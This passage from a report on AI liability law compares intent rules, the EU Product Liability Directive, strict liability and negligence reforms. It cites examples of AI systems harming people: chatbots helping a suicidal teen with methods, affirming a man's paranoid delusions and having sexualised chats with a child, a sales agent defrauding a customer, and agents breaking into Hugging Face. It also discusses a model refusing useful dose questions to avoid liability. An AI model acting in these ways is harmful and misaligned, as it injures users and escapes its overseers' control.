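These concerns are reasonable, but they don't show that a law needs to require intent. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer isn't liable for every statistical difference, and it can repeat a worrying test on fresh data. Colorado's 2024 act also gave companies a good deal of certainty by presuming that those that did the required paperwork had used reasonable care. The complaint about cost is stronger, particularly for small businesses, though the act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest requirements.

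There is little evidence on how liability affects innovation, because the Colorado act never took effect. California has always allowed negligence claims against technology companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored AB 316, told legislators that the state's ordinary liability rules protect consumers "while reliably fostering innovation". However, companies could be based in California for other reasons, despite the cost of lawsuits there.

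One argument against requiring intent is that AI systems can discriminate without anyone meaning them to. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* explains that bias can enter a model through its designers' assumptions or its training data, yet Texas law considers the mental state of developers and deployers. The designers of the healthcare algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients wanted to predict costs. There was probably no evidence that they intended to discriminate, so they would not have been liable under a rule like Texas's, even though the patients who missed out on care were harmed just the same.

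Under an intent requirement, companies also benefit from ignorance even more than they do under a negligence rule, because it is hard to argue that a company intended an effect it never measured.

In Texas, a person injured by a careless AI developer can generally still sue for negligence, so the Act's narrowness matters most for harms that negligence law covers badly, such as discrimination. Intent is also a fair condition for some penalties. A state has good reason to fine a company $200,000 for building a chatbot to encourage suicide, but less reason to apply the same ban to a company whose safeguards failed.

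The weakest part of the Texas approach is that a company can know its system has an unlawful effect, keep running it unchanged, and not be liable. Legislators could fix this by extending the discrimination ban to cover such conduct, without imposing a general duty of care. The retailer that read the figures and kept its hiring tool would then be liable, but a retailer with no reason to suspect a problem would not.

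## Liability without proof of fault

If the pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends an adult dose for a child despite thorough testing, negligence law leaves the family to bear the loss. Strict liability would make the chain pay. The European Union will apply a version of strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. American scholars disagree about whether AI needs a stricter rule than negligence.

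### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines products to include software, which the 1985 rules it replaces had left unclear. According to the directive's preamble, this holds whether the software runs on the customer's device or over the internet, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its chatbot a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supplier isn't acting commercially.

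A claimant has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The pharmacy's chatbot would almost certainly be defective, however well the chain had tested it.

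The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. If the pharmacy chain sold a branded chatbot built on another company's defective model, the family could recover the full amount from either company. A company that substantially modifies a product also counts as its manufacturer, and this might include some companies that fine-tune models. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer.

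Several rules help claimants with evidence:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
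- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one will help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so it is much easier for a claimant to show only that the fact is likely. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there.

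Liability under the directive isn't completely strict. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although states can remove this defence for some products. The defence resembles foreseeability, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the defect arose after release, unless the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

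The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. It excludes property and data used only for work. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. It also does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help JPMorgan's customers, who, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), must bear the loss when an AI agent loses money.

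EU states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into their own law. There appears to be no reliable list of the states that have done so. Transposition matters to victims because a directive can't by itself impose duties on private companies. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Under *Francovich* (1991), victims can also claim compensation from a state whose failure to transpose a directive cost them money.

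### A chatbot death under the directive

Suppose an American company releases a chatbot in Spain in 2027, after Spain has written the directive into national law. A 16-year-old dies by suicide after the chatbot gives him the kind of help with methods that Adam Raine's parents allege their son received in California.

His parents would avoid several of the Raines' difficulties. They wouldn't have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, or show that a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations sooner. The company couldn't use its terms of service to limit its liability, because the directive forbids that. The boy's chat history should be enough to make the claim plausible, and the court could then order the company to produce its safety tests and any warnings its software had generated.

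The company's best argument would be that the parents are complaining about information, which the preamble says is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But unlike a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, the chatbot generated replies to a particular boy who had told it he was suicidal, so the parents could fairly say that the software itself behaved unsafely. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between design and ideas in *Garcia*.

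Proving causation would depend on how the parents described the defect. The court could presume the link if the defect was helping a suicidal person with methods, because suicide is a typical result of such help, but it is a much less typical result of flattery. The company could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the boy would have died anyway. If the parents won, they would probably receive far less than an American jury might award, because the directive provides no punitive damages and leaves compensation for grief to national law.

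### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. It could have helped with harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports a different explanation from Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who told the European Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal, but national governments were reluctant and nobody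 expected an agreement soon. The two explanations can both be true, since a proposal that is unlikely to pass is easy to drop when the aim is to simplify the law.

Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want to revive the AI Liability Directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate that act, points out that its fines punish a company without compensating its victims, and his is the stronger argument. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in use in the EU.

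### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued for stricter rules in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan. When an AI company sells a product, the price reflects the company's costs and the product's value to the buyer, but not the danger to everyone else. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will weigh that danger as if it were its own.

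In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have waited six months for better safety tools. A developer under strict liability would have to consider waiting. Weil also argues that nobody yet knows which steps make advanced AI safe, so it makes sense to give the companies with the most expertise a reason to find out.

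American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Weil would treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems the same way. But ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full damages. Weil puts the limit of current insurance policies at about $10 billion.

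His solution is punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The court would add the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. In his example, releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected death toll is 100 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second, counting only people alive today. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected cost is $81 billion.

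The size of each award also depends on how often such a risk produces a smaller accident first:

punitive damages per case = expected uninsurable harm ÷ expected number of smaller accidents that reach court

If a developer taking this risk can expect one such accident, the award is $81 billion. If there is only a 10% chance of one, the award has to be $810 billion to have the same effect, and few companies could pay it. The proposal therefore works best if such accidents usually precede catastrophes.

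Weil would add the most to the award when preventing the smaller accident would also help prevent the catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a plausible candidate, unlike a chatbot reciting song lyrics, because better containment would also guard against much worse escapes.

The figures would be very hard to settle in court. An expert who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion would cut that part of the award from $80 billion to $80 million. Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes, but argues that developers would still face the right incentive as long as the mistakes weren't biased. That is true in theory, but nobody could check for bias with probabilities this small.

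Current law is a further obstacle because, as Weil acknowledges, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to compensation. The Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times compensation would be valid. If a break-in did $5 million of damage, a ninefold award would be $45 million, less than a thousandth of what Weil's example requires.

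Strict liability for AI would probably require legislation, since courts are unlikely to adopt it by themselves, as Ryan Calo predicts. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

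### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that these answers are worth $100 million a year in total, of which the developer earns $10 million, and that a few people use the information to hurt themselves, causing $20 million in harm. Society is $80 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would have to pay for the harm. It would lose $10 million overall, so it would train its model to refuse such questions. Under negligence law, a court could find that answering was reasonable. If so, the developer would keep answering, and the people who were hurt, or their families, would bear the $20 million.

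Weil responds that governments should subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer could take the money and still have its model refuse to discuss doses. A subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine any government running such a scheme. This reply is strong for general-purpose chatbots but weaker for driverless cars, where most of the benefit goes to passengers who pay for the ride.

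He also describes a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner uses his skills to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. No sensible court would hold the developer liable just for teaching him. The example is a good argument against strict liability for every harm an AI system contributes to, but Weil's version covers only abnormally dangerous systems.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could identify the models dangerous enough for strict liability. One model might be able to attack a power grid by itself, another to find flaws in sophisticated software, and a third to find flaws only in simple programs. They differ mainly in how much harm they might do, so a court drawing the line would have to weigh risks and benefits much as it does in a negligence case. American courts have also tended to apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who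 sell them, though that wouldn't protect a company that was running the model itself, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Courts have also tended to apply it only to uncommon activities, and using powerful models may soon be too common to qualify.

He is less hostile to product liability and accepts that extending it to AI may be right on balance. But it usually applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed, so it could miss models used internally, stolen models and many open releases. He also worries that it would focus a jury on the finished product and its customers, when the important question might be how the company behaved towards everyone else.

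Another proposal is to make companies vicariously liable for their AI systems, as they are for employees. One difficulty is choosing a standard for judging the AI's conduct, which Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem. An employer is generally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and courts decide whether an employee was careless by comparing them with a reasonable person. It is unclear whether courts should compare an AI doctor with a human doctor, with other AI systems, or with the best system available. If they used the human doctor as the standard, a company might escape liability for an error that any competing system would have avoided.

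### A fraud that nobody intended

Negligence law also has a serious gap for purely financial losses. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Suppose the agent invents a used van and persuades her to pay $12,000 for it. She can't easily sue for fraud, because no person knew that the van didn't exist and the agent is not a legal person. She can't sue the developer for negligence either, because developers generally have no duty to protect strangers from such losses.

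Courts limit claims for financial loss because one careless act can cost many people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak at a storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes, and nearby businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't sue in negligence for lost income alone, partly because there was no clear way to decide which businesses could recover and which couldn't. Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, including those with certain professional advisers.

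The rules on emotional harm are similarly narrow. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a car hit a boy while his mother was nearby. The same court rejected her claim for distress because she had neither seen nor heard the accident. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that has sexualised conversations with a child and leaves the child severely distressed but physically unhurt. He concludes that existing negligence law offers no remedy in this case either.

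He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem", which slightly overstates the gap. If a business used the sales agent, the customer might get her money back from that business under contract or consumer protection law. English law might also treat the agent's words as the business's own negligent misstatement. But these routes don't make the careless developer liable, and they are no use if the business is bankrupt. The European Union directive wouldn't cover the $12,000 either, though it could cover the harm to the child if a doctor diagnosed a psychological condition.

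### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The customer could then recover her $12,000 if she proved that the developer had been careless. Courts would not have to hear every complaint about money lost through bad advice, because an honest mistake about tax is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong.

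Fraud is difficult because it requires a person to know that a statement is false, and a court would have to decide what it means for a model to meet that condition. California's law on catastrophic risk raises the same question about murder and theft. He also suggests basing the duty on clear expectations of safety, which may be easier to apply, since anyone can see that a sales agent shouldn't take money for a van that doesn't exist, whatever the model "knew".

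His second reform, the malfunction rule, would let a jury infer carelessness from what the model did. Courts already do this in some accidents. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court let him win without showing what the warehouse staff had done wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. Similarly, if a chatbot urged a child towards suicide, or confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him, that behaviour would be enough to take the case to a jury.

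Ramakrishnan expects that most families in such cases would eventually find evidence of carelessness, but he is concerned about the cost of looking for it. Suppose a claim is worth $1 million, the family has a 50% chance of winning, and experts on the developer's tests would cost $400,000. On average the family gains only $100,000 by suing, so the company can settle cheaply. If the transcript alone is enough to get the case to a jury and the family's costs fall to $50,000, the average gain rises to $450,000, even if the chance of winning stays the same. Under a stronger version of the rule, the company would have to prove that it had taken care.

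Neither reform would help the family in the pharmacy case. Giving a child an adult dose is an obvious malfunction, so their case would reach a jury. But the chain could show that it had tested thoroughly, and a jury that followed the law would find for the chain.

### Disagreements over a common rule

The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project announced in 2024, aims to produce common principles for judges and legislators. The Institute is a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Courts often follow its Restatements, which summarise existing law, but there are too few rulings on AI to summarise. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so both the fraud and the distressed child fall outside it.

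Ramakrishnan leads the project with Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, but their articles suggest they may disagree about malfunctions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticises the Institute's latest Restatement for defining a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer designs to inflate under specific conditions. If it inflates correctly and the passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. But AI developers give their systems goals such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from the developer's intention and makes the developer strictly liable, however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

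One definition of a malfunction that Ramakrishnan offers for his own rule is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. This seems open to the same objection. A developer that told its model never to discuss suicide methods would be easier to sue than one that gave no such instruction. The disincentive to give instructions would be weaker under his rule, because the developer could still win by showing that it took care. He also allows courts to count intentions that a careful developer would have had, so a developer that gave no instruction could still be liable. Defining a malfunction by society's expectations would be simpler and would avoid the problem.

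The European Union directive contains a milder form of the tax. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts deciding whether it is defective must consider any failure to prevent it. A company selling a filter for suicidal messages might therefore face more liability than one selling a chatbot without a filter, unless courts also expect chatbots to include a filter.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, question whether AI should have a common liability rule. They argue for negligence in some settings, and for product liability, strict liability or special legislation in others. They also think scholars exaggerate how much a model's opacity prevents proof. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule relies on much the same idea, so they mainly disagree with him about whether negligence should be the foundation.

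Henderson's view in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) is closer to Ramakrishnan's. He points out that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot don't pose the same danger, and sees no theory that would justify a strict liability rule just for AI. He would leave catastrophic risks to specific legislation and use insurance to cover most harms for which nobody is legally responsible.

Different rules make sense for different dangers, but they have a drawback that Abraham and Sharkey's approach can't entirely avoid. The same model might run a toy, advise a patient and write software for a bank, so the parties would have to argue about which rule applied before anyone could discuss the injury. Parties are already having this argument in the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco.

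Geistfeld has a separate objection to making AI businesses strictly liable for all the injuries they cause. According to the American Law Institute, he argues that supporters ignore how much this would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. If health insurance already pays for a broken leg, a lawsuit may mostly move the bill to another insurer and add lawyers' fees. The objection is weaker for people without health insurance, and for losses it doesn't cover, such as a parent's lost earnings.

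### Compensation, care and disclosure

Which regime works best depends on whether the aim is to compensate victims, make developers more careful, or persuade them to reveal what they know.

| Regime | Compensation | Incentive to take care | Incentive to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Only with proof of carelessness, and rarely for financial or emotional harm alone | Good for familiar precautions, weak for new dangers | Poor |
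| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's reforms | More kinds of harm and cheaper claims, but still nothing without carelessness | Better | Somewhat better |
| EU directive | Good for injured people, none for companies or purely financial loss | Strong for products on sale, weak for testing | Good for existing records |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI | Good for the systems covered, if the company can pay | Strong, but may discourage useful features | Mixed |
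| Weil's punitive damages | More than the victim lost | The only one aimed at uninsurable disasters | Probably the worst |
| Vicarious liability | Could cover fraud by an AI agent | Depends on the baseline | Mixed |

For someone injured by a product on sale, the EU directive is the best of these. It would compensate the family in the pharmacy case, and its knowledge defence can excuse producers for dangers that nobody could have found. Ramakrishnan's reforms would do more for victims of fraud and of harm during tests.

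Disclosure is the hardest problem for strict liability, because a developer's own research can help a claimant even when fault need not be proved. Weil's proposal would give developers a new reason to withhold their findings, since an internal memo putting the chance of extinction at one in a million could be worth $80 billion to a claimant. Weil might reply that the same sum would make the developer reluctant to release the system, but that would depend on the developer expecting a court to learn the true probability.

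Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule gives developers a modest reason to keep good records, because a company facing a jury needs evidence that it was careful. The EU directive goes further by presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence, but it can't require a company to disclose the results of tests it never ran. Neither gives a company much reason to investigate a danger that no one else suspects.

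European legislators could close part of that gap without a new liability law. Courts applying the directive already presume that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage suffered. If the law required developers to test how their chatbots respond in long conversations with suicidal users, a company that skipped the test would face that presumption after a death and would have no test results to rebut it with.
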